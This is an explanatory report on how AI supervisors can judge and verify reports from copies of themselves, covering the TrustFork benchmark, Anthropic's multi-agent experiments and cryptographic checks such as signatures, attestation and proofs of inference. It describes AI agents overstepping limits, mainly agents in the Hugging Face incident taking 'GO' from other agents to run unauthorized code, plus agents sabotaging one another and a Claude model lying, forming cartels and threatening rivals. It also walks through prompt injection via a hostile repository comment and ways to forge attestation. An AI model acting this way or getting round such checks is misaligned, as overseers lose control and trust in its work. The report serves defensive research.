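An attacker can also improve the odds by testing texts in advance. If one text in 20 reliably works on a model, an attacker who can run that model privately has a 90% chance of finding one within 45 tries, and can then use it against every copy. The attacker would need about 18,000 tries for the same chance of finding one text that defeats three independent systems. But if the attacker can fit three texts into one file without them interfering with one another, about 66 tries per system would be enough. Using different models therefore protects much better against an untested attack than against one prepared for each model.

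## Do AI systems believe their own copies too readily?

A false report does harm only if the supervisor acts on it. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often that happens, usually by placing one bad source among several good ones and recording which account the supervisor accepted. They provide only indirect evidence about copies, because some compared models from the supervisor's own family (related models from one developer) with models from other families, and another used scripts as the sources.

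### One bad subordinate among four

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* introduced TrustFork, a set of 1,890 tasks in which a supervisor works with four subordinates. Three of them serve the user. The fourth has a private instruction to behave dangerously, which may mean playing down security risks, carrying out a particular attack, or winning important work by sounding confident. This subordinate resembles a hijacked copy, with sound weights but a bad context. The supervisor can't open or change files itself, so it has to decide from the replies which subordinates to believe and give work to.

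In one task, a user wants to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool, but the tool's script deletes every cache directory. The researchers had switched the labels that told the supervisor which subordinates belonged to its family. The supervisor let a subordinate from outside the family, labelled as a member, run the tool, while the actual member only inspected the script. Another subordinate checked the work after the deletion, and the run still ended as a success.

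The labels showed each subordinate's model name, its tier (the developer's best model or a cheaper one) or its family relationship to the supervisor, depending on the task. Some labels were false, and some tasks used neutral letters instead of labels. In some teams, all four subordinates were exact copies of the supervisor, while other teams mixed model families.

Eight models acted as supervisors, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 but no Claude model. The researchers ran each model in up to three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi), for a total of 16 model-harness combinations and 27,826 valid runs.

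When another subordinate contradicted the risky response, the supervisor still acted on it in an average of 72.0% of cases across the 16 combinations, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. Acting on the response meant either adopting its recommendation or letting it determine what the team did.

The 72.0% figure applies only to cases with a contradiction, and many runs had none. In 760 of the benchmark's runs, or 2.7%, the risky subordinate kept its authority after a contradiction. When supervisors could choose how many subordinates to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response. Even when they had to consult all four, 48.8% produced none.

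Acting on a risky response didn't always cause damage. Under OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 acted on risky responses in every contradicted case, but its runs averaged only 13.6 on a 100-point scale of final harm. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.6% of contradicted cases and averaged 20.5.

Consulting more subordinates helped only partly. Among tasks where at least one subordinate gave an unsafe response, consulting all four cut the share in which the supervisor adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share in which the risk carried through to the rest of the work fell by only five percentage points. One reason is that the extra replies brought support for the unsafe response as well as objections to it. Supporting evidence appeared in 64.5% of these tasks, up from 39.0%, and contradicting evidence appeared in 35.2%, up from 16.2%. With all four consulted, a safer response was available in 84.0% of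 tasks but decided the outcome in 25.0%.

### What a label changes

The supervisor obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly showed which subordinates belonged to its family, and in 74.6% when the family labels were reversed.

The effect was much smaller by the time the supervisor made its decision. With the labels reversed, the supervisor based its decision mainly on the risky subordinate's response in 31.7% of tasks, up from 23.8%. That response governed what the team did in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%.

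Even these differences may not come entirely from the labels. In the examples described, the mix of models changed along with the label, so different subordinates may account for part of the increase. The reversal also doesn't prove that supervisors favour their relatives, because in one example the risky subordinate received more authority when it was labelled an outsider.

The mixed teams give better evidence of favouritism. Supervisors in these teams gave the subordinate from their true model family about 20 percentage points more of the work than an equal share. A supervisor may have good reasons to prefer a familiar model, such as knowing what it can do, but the preference also helps an attacker who has hijacked that subordinate.

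Earlier research had found that labels change how models weigh information. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that models have hidden preferences among sources, and that these preferences influence what the models write. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* cites evidence that an agent that trusts a source tends to look for confirmation of that source's claims. In TrustFork, labels still mattered after contradicting evidence had arrived. At that stage, swapping two subordinates' model names raised adoption of the risky response from 58.0% to 69.9%.

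Corrections from the same family were also less effective. When all four subordinates had replied and there was evidence against the risky response, the supervisor still preferred that response in 24.0% of tasks if the correction came from the same family, compared with 3.3% if it came from another family.

The make-up of the teams may explain part of this gap. If every subordinate belongs to one family, the correction and the risky response both come from that family, so the supervisor can't use their origins to choose between them. Such teams are included in the 24.0% figure but can't be included in the 3.3% figure, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of team. For a supervisor that works only with its own copies, 24.0% is the more relevant figure.

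Corrections also had to come early. The risk persisted in 13.4% of tasks when the supervisor changed its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so later. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

Some apparent cases of misplaced trust arose because the supervisor never received a safer response. Such a response reached the supervisor in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode but only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when the harness had started every subordinate that the supervisor requested. The rate also varied with the supervising model. Under OpenClaw, it was 61.0% for GLM-5.2 and 7.0% for Minimax-M2.5. A supervisor can't be blamed for ignoring an objection it never received, although it could follow up on a missing reply.

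### Why proving identities did not help

The researchers tried three defences. They hid the subordinates' identities, supplied proof that the displayed identities were genuine, or required a check before any change to the files. The table shows the average harm score (lower is better) at the end of the runs.

| Harness | No defence | Identities hidden | Identities proved | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
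| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Proving identities raised the harm score in every harness, though by only 0.2 points under OpenClaw. The researchers think this happened because proof keeps the label in view and makes it more credible. The proof did not cover the private instructions that made one subordinate risky.

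Under Pi, proof of identity improved six of the eight measures, including how often the supervisor noticed a risk.

Hiding identities helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 results (eight measures in each of three harnesses). The supervisor noticed risks better and revised its judgments more readily. But final harm still rose slightly under OpenCode and Pi, so hiding identities improved the supervisor's decisions more reliably than it reduced harm.

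Requiring a check beforehand improved six of the eight measures under OpenCode and Pi, but raised the average time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds. Under OpenClaw, where supervisors seldom received a safer response, the requirement made six of the eight measures worse.

All the tests of defences used one supervising model, Minimax-M3, and other models might respond differently. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the benchmark runs. On a sample of 96 runs, it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time about whether the supervisor had acted on a contradicted risky response. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72. The judge was reliable enough to show large patterns, but differences of a point or two in the table deserve little weight.

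### Learning that one source lies

TrustFork mostly tests a single decision about whom to believe, but a supervisor that works with the same sources for longer can learn from their mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model, the listener, made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted "scouts", which reported on overlapping parts of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

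The overlap made the liar detectable. If two honest scouts report that traffic on a road is moving at 50 miles an hour and the liar reports 20, the listener has a reason to doubt the liar's later reports, including those about roads that no other scout has seen.

Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple policies. One averaged all the reports, however often they conflicted. The other ignored the liar once contradictions with two other scouts had identified it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

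This is encouraging for systems whose copies check some of the same material. In the seven-repository example, however, each copy inspects a different repository, so no other copy's report would contradict a false "clean". The scripted liar was also easier to catch than a careful attacker, who could have a hijacked copy report truthfully until the attacker needs it to lie.

### When the lone dissenter is right

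The same post describes the opposite failure. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts known to the whole group favored the worse option, but individual agents had additional facts showing that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, and human groups often fail it because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

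A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 reached a majority for the right option in about 85% of cases, but groups on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. If four agents voted by tossing coins, at least three would pick the right option 31% of the time (5/16). Groups on the other models therefore did about as badly as chance, or worse, even though their members had enough information between them to choose correctly.

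Excessive distrust only partly explains the group's failure. For the group to succeed, an agent has to recognize that its private fact matters and keep pressing it, and the others have to give that fact enough weight. The voting results don't show which step failed.

Making agents more suspicious would help with a lying scout but could make a hidden-profile group worse. Suppose a supervisor hears one report that contradicts three others and has no other information. Let *q* be the chance that the lone source is wrong, and let *s* be how often the supervisor dismisses such a source. The supervisor errs when it believes a lone source that is wrong or dismisses one that is right, so its error rate is:

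(1 − *s*)*q* + *s*(1 − *q*)

Raising *s* shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. If *q* is 30%, a supervisor that always dismisses lone sources is wrong 70% of the time, and one that always believes them is wrong 30% of the time. No setting of *s* can bring the error rate below 30%. To do better, the supervisor needs a way to tell an honest dissenter from a liar, such as the source's past accuracy or evidence the supervisor can examine.

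Listeners in the scout experiment could learn from a history of reports, while members of the hidden-profile groups made only one decision and so had to judge the facts themselves. Mythos 5 did well on both tasks, which suggests that a more capable model can reduce both kinds of error by telling good reports from bad ones.

Anthropic points out that human institutions make trust conditional in ways that agents mostly can't yet. Courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and the risk of a bad reputation discourages people from misleading others. Reputation is a poor guide to copies because a fresh copy has no history of its own, and if the supervisor relies on the good record of other copies, it will also trust a hijacked one.

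Copies can also be too quick to distrust one another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three instances of the same model had to convert one program into three different programming languages, without knowing about one another at first. Each was following its own legitimate instructions, but with every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Mythos 5 agents eventually reached a truce in 98% of runs, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled.

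### Taking orders from other agents

A copy may also accept instructions that another copy has no right to give. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 repeatedly accepted such instructions. One internal research model drove most of the attack, so many of the agents were copies of one another. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, and none had authority over the others.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, after recognizing that this was unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" on the hidden message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission, noting "GO authorization arrived!", and continued. The message contained no evidence that anyone entitled to approve the attack had done so.

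Some agents went further and organized the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that one self-appointed coordinator had sent out hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided into smaller tasks and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

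The agents did not always defer. Some read the message board, recognized that other agents were breaking into real systems, and refused to take part. Others objected to particular tactics. According to Arent's notes on OpenAI's conference talk about the incident, the agents also suspected an impostor among them and discussed signing their messages cryptographically.

Anderson writes that OpenAI believes training models to work as subordinates was an important reason they deferred to other agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives a narrower account. OpenAI trains its leading models with a collaboration tool that lets them start subordinates, delegate tasks and exchange information. The company thinks models began to look for other agents to work with, even when the tool was switched off, because cooperation had been useful in this training. Further training then reinforced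 the habit. This explains why the agents set up unauthorized channels, but not why they obeyed what they read there.

The stronger claim is still plausible. If almost all the assignments a model receives from other agents in training are legitimate, and it is rewarded for completing them, it has little incentive to learn to check who sent them. It might then treat anything that looks like an assignment as one. Researchers could test this by comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained as subordinates.

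The circumstances were also unusual, since the agents had reduced safeguards, many had impossible tasks, and some worked on them for a very long time. OpenAI later found that agents taking the same cybersecurity test could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they had ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions. That test measured break-ins, so it doesn't show whether the agents would also have obeyed one another less.

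OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions. Such training can have side effects. Anderson describes how Anthropic gave a Claude model business-specific training and also trained it to resist hostile agents. In a simulated business competition, the model then lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened its rivals. This behaviour disappeared after Anthropic removed both kinds of training from Opus 4.8, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

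### What developers tell their models to do

The two companies' published rules already address many of these situations. In Claude's constitution, an agent's authority depends on its role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity it is, so a Claude supervisor need not obey its subordinates, even when they are copies of itself. If two Claude instances represent different people in a negotiation, neither has to obey the other.

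The constitution is less precise about what Claude should believe. Anthropic tells Claude to use good judgement about the information it receives. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. A report from a copy fits neither example well, since the copy may be highly capable and still have read something hostile. Claude may also treat another agent with suspicion once it is clear that the agent is hostile, but a hijacked copy that reports only the word "clean" gives no such sign.

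OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out rules for OpenAI's models and the reasons behind them. At its core is a "chain of command", which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, which discusses an early version, gives the order as platform, developer, user, then tools. That version also instructed models to treat instructions inside files and tool outputs as information by default, much as Anthropic's rule does.

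By that standard, the "GO" message had no authority, because it reached the agent through software for installing packages and neither the developer nor the user had sent it. The agent's response therefore clearly broke the rule, though Anderson cautions that it was still unclear how much alignment training the models had received. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes.

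The failures in TrustFork are harder to judge by these rules. GPT-5.6 Sol acted on contradicted risky responses about half the time, but a supervisor can do that even if it treats a response purely as information, as both companies ask, because it can still give that information too much weight.

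## How can it establish who sent a report and what program produced it?

A supervisor that receives the message "clean" under the fourth copy's name can check who sent it and what program produced it. Ordinary cryptography can identify the sender reliably and with little computation. Finding out what program was running on another machine is much harder.

### How a signature works

A digital signature depends on two linked numbers called keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. To sign a report, the sender's software uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from the report's text. The recipient's software then checks the signature against the report and the public key. The check succeeds only if somebody used the matching private key to sign exactly that text, so it fails if an attacker changes "flawed" to "clean" along the way.

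A signature alone doesn't show when the sender made it. An attacker could record a genuine "clean", plant a flaw in the repository a week later, and send the old message again. The usual defence against this replay attack is a random number that the supervisor uses only once. In the seven-repository example, it would work like this:

1. The supervisor sends the fourth copy its assignment, along with a new random number.
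2. The copy inspects the repository and writes its report.
3. The copy's software signs the report together with the random number, the name of the repository and the exact version of the files.
4. The supervisor's software tests the signature with the fourth copy's public key, confirms that the number is the one it sent, and never accepts that number again.

The version matters because somebody could add a flaw after the inspection. The signature would still be valid, but the supervisor could see that it applied to an older version of the files.

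Requiring signatures keeps out people who have no key. In a simulation from *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an undefended system stopped an outsider without credentials only 20% of the time, and only because the model refused the request. With signatures required, the system stopped the outsider every time.

### Why each copy needs its own key

People often prove who they are with a secret, such as a password, but a secret can't distinguish copies that all know it. If the model learned a password in training, every copy would have it, and so would anyone who stole the weights. A password in the standard instructions would reach every copy that received them. A forked subordinate would also inherit any secret in the supervisor's conversation.

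Behaviour doesn't identify a copy either, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, because it varies from run to run.

Each copy therefore needs a separate private key, preferably stored where the model can't read it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) criticizes the common practice of giving agents broad, exportable credentials protected by controls "that the agent itself can be talked out of". It proposes keeping the keys in hardware that signs on request without revealing them. A hijacked copy could still request a signature on a false report, but it couldn't give the attacker the key to use elsewhere.

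The supervisor also needs to know which public key belongs to which copy. It relies on a root of trust, which is a key, device or person it assumes to be sound. The root signs a certificate linking, for example, a certain public key to the fourth copy until six o'clock. The supervisor then needs to know only the root's public key in advance. If somebody steals the copy's private key, the root can revoke the certificate, and a short expiry time limits the damage if nobody notices the theft.

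Companies already do this for ordinary programs. *AI Identity* describes SPIRE, software that issues credentials to running programs. Before issuing a credential, SPIRE checks details such as the program's user account, its packaged software and the machine it runs on, so a rogue program on the same machine can't get another program's credential just by requesting it. But seven copies started from the same package under the same account might all pass the same checks, so the harness would need to give each copy a distinct identity at startup.

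The root is an attractive target because whoever controls it can create valid identities. One precaution is to divide its authority among five key holders and require signatures from any three. This works best if the holders are unlikely to fail together, so they shouldn't all be copies of the same model.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses legal responsibility for AI agents, notes that anyone can check which key authorized an action without deciding whether "the same" agent persists from one moment to the next. However, anything that can use the key can act under the identity attached to it. A signing key kept among the credentials that agents share on Anthropic's developer platform would therefore not show which agent had signed a report.

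A key store can also record what the user asked for. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes a system that ties the user's exact request to the session before the agent reads any outside material, and the agent can't change that record afterwards. This could expose a hijacked copy that tries to sign something unrelated to its task. It wouldn't expose a false verdict of "clean", because the user did ask for a verdict on the repository.

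### How a group of agents invented signing

The OpenAI agents that shared a hidden message board in July 2026 had no root of trust. Any of them could post under any name. Around 07:00 UTC on July 13, one agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and triggered an action by mistake. A different agent worried that somebody might do the same maliciously.

An agent called CDA23 then announced that future "GO" messages would need a signature, and the board received a public key for checking them. The signatures used Ed25519, a common scheme, and appeared at the end of each signed message.

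Some agents used the system carefully. One checked the signatures on the first signed message and two later ones, then posted that it had verified them and would hold off as requested. Another created its own key to use only for important approvals and acknowledgements. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had posted public keys and 429 messages had been signed, according to METR.

No authority had vouched for any of these keys. An agent claimed a name by posting a key under it, and later signatures showed only that the messages came from whoever held that key. Engineers call this trust on first use. It protects against accidental mix-ups, like the one on July 13, and against impostors who arrive after the real agent has posted its key. But if an impostor had posted a key under another agent's name first, the other agents would have had no cryptographic reason to reject that key.

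METR also found an agent that considered checking a signature but apparently didn't. It acted on the message and then posted that it had done so "per SIGNED" authorization. An unchecked signature doesn't establish who sent a message, because anyone can type a string that looks like one. A supervisor could avoid this failure by having the harness check every signature and discard the messages that fail before the model sees them.

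### How a machine can prove what it is running

An attacker could alter the fourth copy's weights without changing its signing key, and its signatures would still be valid. If the supervisor asked the copy to send its weights and code for inspection, the copy's machine could send the original files while running something else.

The supervisor could also run the files it received and compare their behaviour with the copy's. This test would miss a backdoor unless the supervisor happened to use the trigger. Even if the supervisor were certain that the right program was running, a second program on the same machine could be tampering with its files. In principle, the supervisor could rule this out by giving the machine enough difficult puzzles to use up all its spare computing power, but it would need to know exactly how much the machine had.

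Attestation gets the evidence from the hardware instead. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains how attestation works in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a machine whose contents other software can't read or change. Many of these environments also encrypt their memory.

When the protected software starts, the machine computes a fingerprint of it, called a measurement, which changes if the software changes. The supervisor, or a program checking on its behalf, sends a new random number so that the machine can't reuse an old answer. The hardware then signs a report containing the measurement and the number, using a key derived from a secret in the processor. The supervisor's software checks that the processor's maker has certified the key, that the number is the one that was sent, and that the measurement matches the expected value.

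Large AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes machines where an Intel processor signs a measurement of the software and an Nvidia GPU supplies its own report. The GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the checks succeed.

Attestation can also connect the sender to the program. If the machine creates the copy's signing key inside the protected environment and includes the public key in the attestation report, a later signature shows that the measured software had access to the key.

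The measurement records the software at launch, so if the weights or the file-reading tool load later, the measured software has to check their fingerprints. The supervisor also needs a trustworthy list of expected measurements, and this list changes with every software update.

Attestation does not yet cover some parts of current machines. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) tested an Nvidia B300 system with several GPUs. The customer could verify that the GPUs were in protected mode, but could not yet obtain attestation of the program that manages the connections between them, or of that program's settings and routing tables.

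### Physical attacks on attestation

In 2025, researchers showed that anyone who possesses a server could cheaply forge its attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarize one of these attacks in *TEE.fail*, for which they built a device that fits between a server's memory and its circuit board and records the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000 with second-hand parts.

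The attack exploits a weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers learned which encrypted values corresponded to known data and used this to work out the attestation key while the processor was signing with it.

With that key, they could sign a report that any software they chose was running under protection. The attack worked on Intel machines that attestation listed as fully up to date. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed the checks while running AI software without protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted other signing keys from protected memory.

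In its announcement on *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained that its protection doesn't cover physical attacks of this kind. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said it can't fix the encryption in current processors with a software update. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the trend has been towards very low overhead, even when this weakens resistance to physical attacks.

Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. He proposes also checking who has custody of the machine. An organization would issue a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it controls, and the supervisor would compare the identifier in the attestation with the one in the certificate. An attacker who extracts a key from a machine the organization doesn't control can't pass this check, because the processor maker's certificate ties the key to that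 machine's processor.

The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel machines, and the organization could revoke a certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. Intel and AMD have related schemes, although AMD's is mainly for cloud companies. In all of these schemes, the supervisor must trust the organization's guards and suppliers as well as the chipmaker.

How much this weakens attestation depends on where the copies run. If all seven are in a well-guarded data centre, an attacker would struggle to install the device. If one runs on a machine rented from a stranger, ordinary attestation offers little protection against that stranger. Physical security isn't always enough. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind attestation from an older AMD server processor.

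### Re-running a sample of the work

The supervisor can also check a copy without trusting the copy's hardware. It gives a machine it trusts the same weights and context, then tests whether the model would have produced the same output. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), this is often three to five times faster than the original run, because a model has to write its tokens one after another but can process a finished text all at once.

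Two machines may run the same program correctly and still give different answers, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

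GPUs keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions, and their order can depend on the type of GPU, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. Occasionally, a tiny difference in the result changes which token the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may be different. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that gave one model the same input 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and got 80 different outputs.

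One solution is to remove the differences. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that produces identical output whenever an honest machine repeats a computation, so the checker only has to test whether two results are equal. This requires control over the hardware and software. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that the usual method needs new versions of many GPU programs, which adds engineering and maintenance work. It proposes replaying the tokens in a fixed order instead. *Hawkeye* (2026) studies how to reproduce the rounding of Nvidia's GPUs.

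Other methods allow for small differences. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found that a model's largest internal values vary little between machines, so their method, *TOPLOC*, saves 128 of them for every 32 tokens the model writes, in a compressed record of 258 bytes. A checker recomputes the values and accepts the output if they are close enough to the saved ones.

The method made no errors in tests. It accepted honest runs on different GPUs and rejected every run with a different model, lower numerical precision or an altered prompt, such as one with a short added instruction to praise tacos. For a model with 13 billion parameters, making the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds.

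Ong and colleagues warn that slight changes to the weights or prompt are much harder to detect, which matters if an attacker can plant a backdoor with a small change. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a record also doesn't show that the model chose the words. An attacker could write "clean" by hand, run the genuine model over the text, and produce a valid record. They call such a record proof of "reconstructability".

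Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise before picking the highest total. If the copy and the checker use the same random seed, they get the same noise. Let ℓ be a token's score, *g* its noise and *T* the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. If the copy reported token *c* and the checker would have chosen token *v*, the gap between them is:

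δ = (ℓᵥ + *Tg*ᵥ) − (ℓ_c + *Tg*_c)

The gap is zero if the tokens match. Rounding can reverse a near tie, but the gap is then small. Suppose the checker computes totals of 9.2 for "flawed" and 4.1 for "clean", but the copy reported "clean". The gap of 5.1 would be a strong sign that somebody changed the model or the word.

More than 98% of tokens matched between honest machines. Token-DiFR could tell almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, when a model's weights had been compressed to four bits per number. Smaller changes, such as storing some of the model's working memory at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models tested, the smallest changes were hard to detect when the honest runs came from different types of GPU, but detection was reliable when the hardware and software matched.

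The copy's machine does no extra work for this test. The checker pays for another pass through the model, which costs at most a few dollars per million tokens for many models. A companion method records compressed internal values for faster detection, and it needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit weights.

These figures come from averaging many tokens, so they don't show that Token-DiFR would catch a single changed word. If an attacker changes only the verdict at the end of a long report, the average gap may barely change. A supervisor that relies on the verdict should also check the largest individual gap. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large gaps helped detect occasional errors.

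Checking every output may take too much computation, but checking a random sample can reveal widespread tampering. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives an example in which a provider tampers with 10% of its responses and a check detects only 1% of the tampered responses it examines. Checking one random response then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and checking about 3,000 has a 95% chance.

Sampling works less well against an attacker who needs only one false report. If one of seven reports is false and the supervisor checks two at random, it will miss the false one 71% of the time, even if its checks are perfect. The supervisor should therefore check every report that could lead to a serious decision.

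Re-running also assumes that the recorded context is accurate. If an attacker has altered the file-reading tool to leave out the flawed file, the checker will get the same incomplete context and the same "clean" result. To catch this, the checker has to fetch the files itself or compare their fingerprints with a trusted list.

The checker also needs the weights. A developer can re-run its own models, and anyone can re-run an open-weight model, but a customer of a company that keeps its weights private can't use these methods without the company's help.

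### What a proof of inference costs

A cryptographic proof can let a checker confirm that a model produced a certain output without rerunning the model or seeing its weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main steps. First, the machine publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that prevents it from substituting different ones later. It then runs the model and proves that the output follows from those weights and the given input.

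Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each number in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets a checker verify such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the machine claims that 2ⁿ terms add up to *v*. The terms are the values of a polynomial *f*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) at every combination of 0s and 1s for its variables.

The machine sends a polynomial *h*(*x*), which is supposed to equal the sum of *f* over all the other variables with *x*₁ = *x*. The checker confirms that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = *v*. It then picks a random number *r* and has the machine prove the value of *h*(*r*) in the same way. Each round removes one variable, so after *n* rounds the checker only has to test one value of *f*.

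If *v* is wrong, *h* must be wrong too, because the correct polynomial would fail the checker's addition. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the machine can escape detection in a round only if *r* is one of those points. If there are *q* possible values of *r*, the machine's chance of escaping detection over all *n* rounds is at most *nd*/*q*.

A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. With *d* = 2 and *q* around 2²⁵⁶, the chance of accepting a false sum is about 60 in 2²⁵⁶, which is negligible. Operations that aren't sums, such as turning scores into probabilities, need a different technique that checks the values against a table.

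Checking a proof usually takes milliseconds to seconds, but making one is slow. Xia and colleagues collected figures for several systems, some of which appear below. The hardware and security settings differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Hardware | Time to prove each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 0.39 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 (124 and 270 million) | CPU servers | 0.34 to 0.94 seconds |
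| zkAgent | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.30 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | One H100 GPU | 0.019 seconds |

The time it takes to prove which program produced a report is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it uses a faster GPU and doesn't hide the weights. *Sable* reports that Anthropic's FlashProve, which does hide them, takes 0.56 picoseconds per token for each parameter that the model uses, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM.

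For a model that uses 20 billion parameters per token, FlashProve would take about 0.011 seconds per token. A copy might read and write a million tokens while inspecting a large repository, and proving them would take about three hours on one GPU, or a week at zkLLM's rate. The job would probably take longer in practice, because FlashProve's figure is for contexts of 1,024 tokens and some of the work grows faster than the length of the text.

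A three-hour wait may be acceptable before a major software release, but not for every message between copies. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to generate a proof as an optimized system takes to process the same input.

Rounding also causes problems for proof systems. Song points out that most of them convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which can make it choose different tokens from the original. A machine that ran the original model correctly then can't prove its output. *FlashProve-Next* instead proves random samples of the original computation. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, making a proof took 450 seconds on a GPU, and checking it took 10 milliseconds.

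Sampling weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a dishonest machine could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song says the system doesn't protect against small changes to the output, which could include changing "flawed" to "clean".

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the computation needed much further by accepting weaker security assumptions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, its method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of the whole computation, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof. The method relies on different models having distinguishable internal values, so it offers less certainty than a full proof.

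### Why a hijacked copy passes every check

The table shows what each method can detect if it works as intended.

| Problem | Signature | Attestation | Re-run | Full proof of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor sent the report | Yes | Only if it covers the signing key | Only if the model would have written something else | Only if the model would have written something else |
| Altered weights | No | Yes, if it covers the weights | Usually, if the change is large enough | Yes |
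| Altered file-reading tool | No | Yes, if it covers the tool | Only if the checker obtains the files itself | No |
| Hijacked copy | No | No | No | No |
| Honest mistake | No | No | No | No |

If the fourth copy obeys a hostile comment in its repository, its software still signs a "clean" report with the correct key and the supervisor's random number, and the machine still passes attestation. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough.

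Re-running the copy doesn't help either. The checker gives the same model the same files, including the hostile comment, and the model writes "clean" again. A proof of inference would establish with near certainty that the genuine model wrote "clean" after reading those files. According to Song, *FlashProve-Next* can't prove that information from outside tools is true.

A stricter harness could reject any context containing material the supervisor hadn't approved. But the supervisor had told the copy to read the repository, which included the hostile comment. Proof of identity may even make the false report more persuasive, as it seemed to do in TrustFork. To find out whether the repository is clean, the supervisor has to check the work itself.

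## Does a second opinion from another copy help?

The most direct way to check the fourth copy's report is to have another copy inspect the same repository and compare the two answers. Developers often run one model many times on the same question and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Extra opinions help when the copies make different mistakes, but if they all make the same mistake, each extra copy only adds to a false consensus.

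### What a vote can remove

Suppose three copies answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

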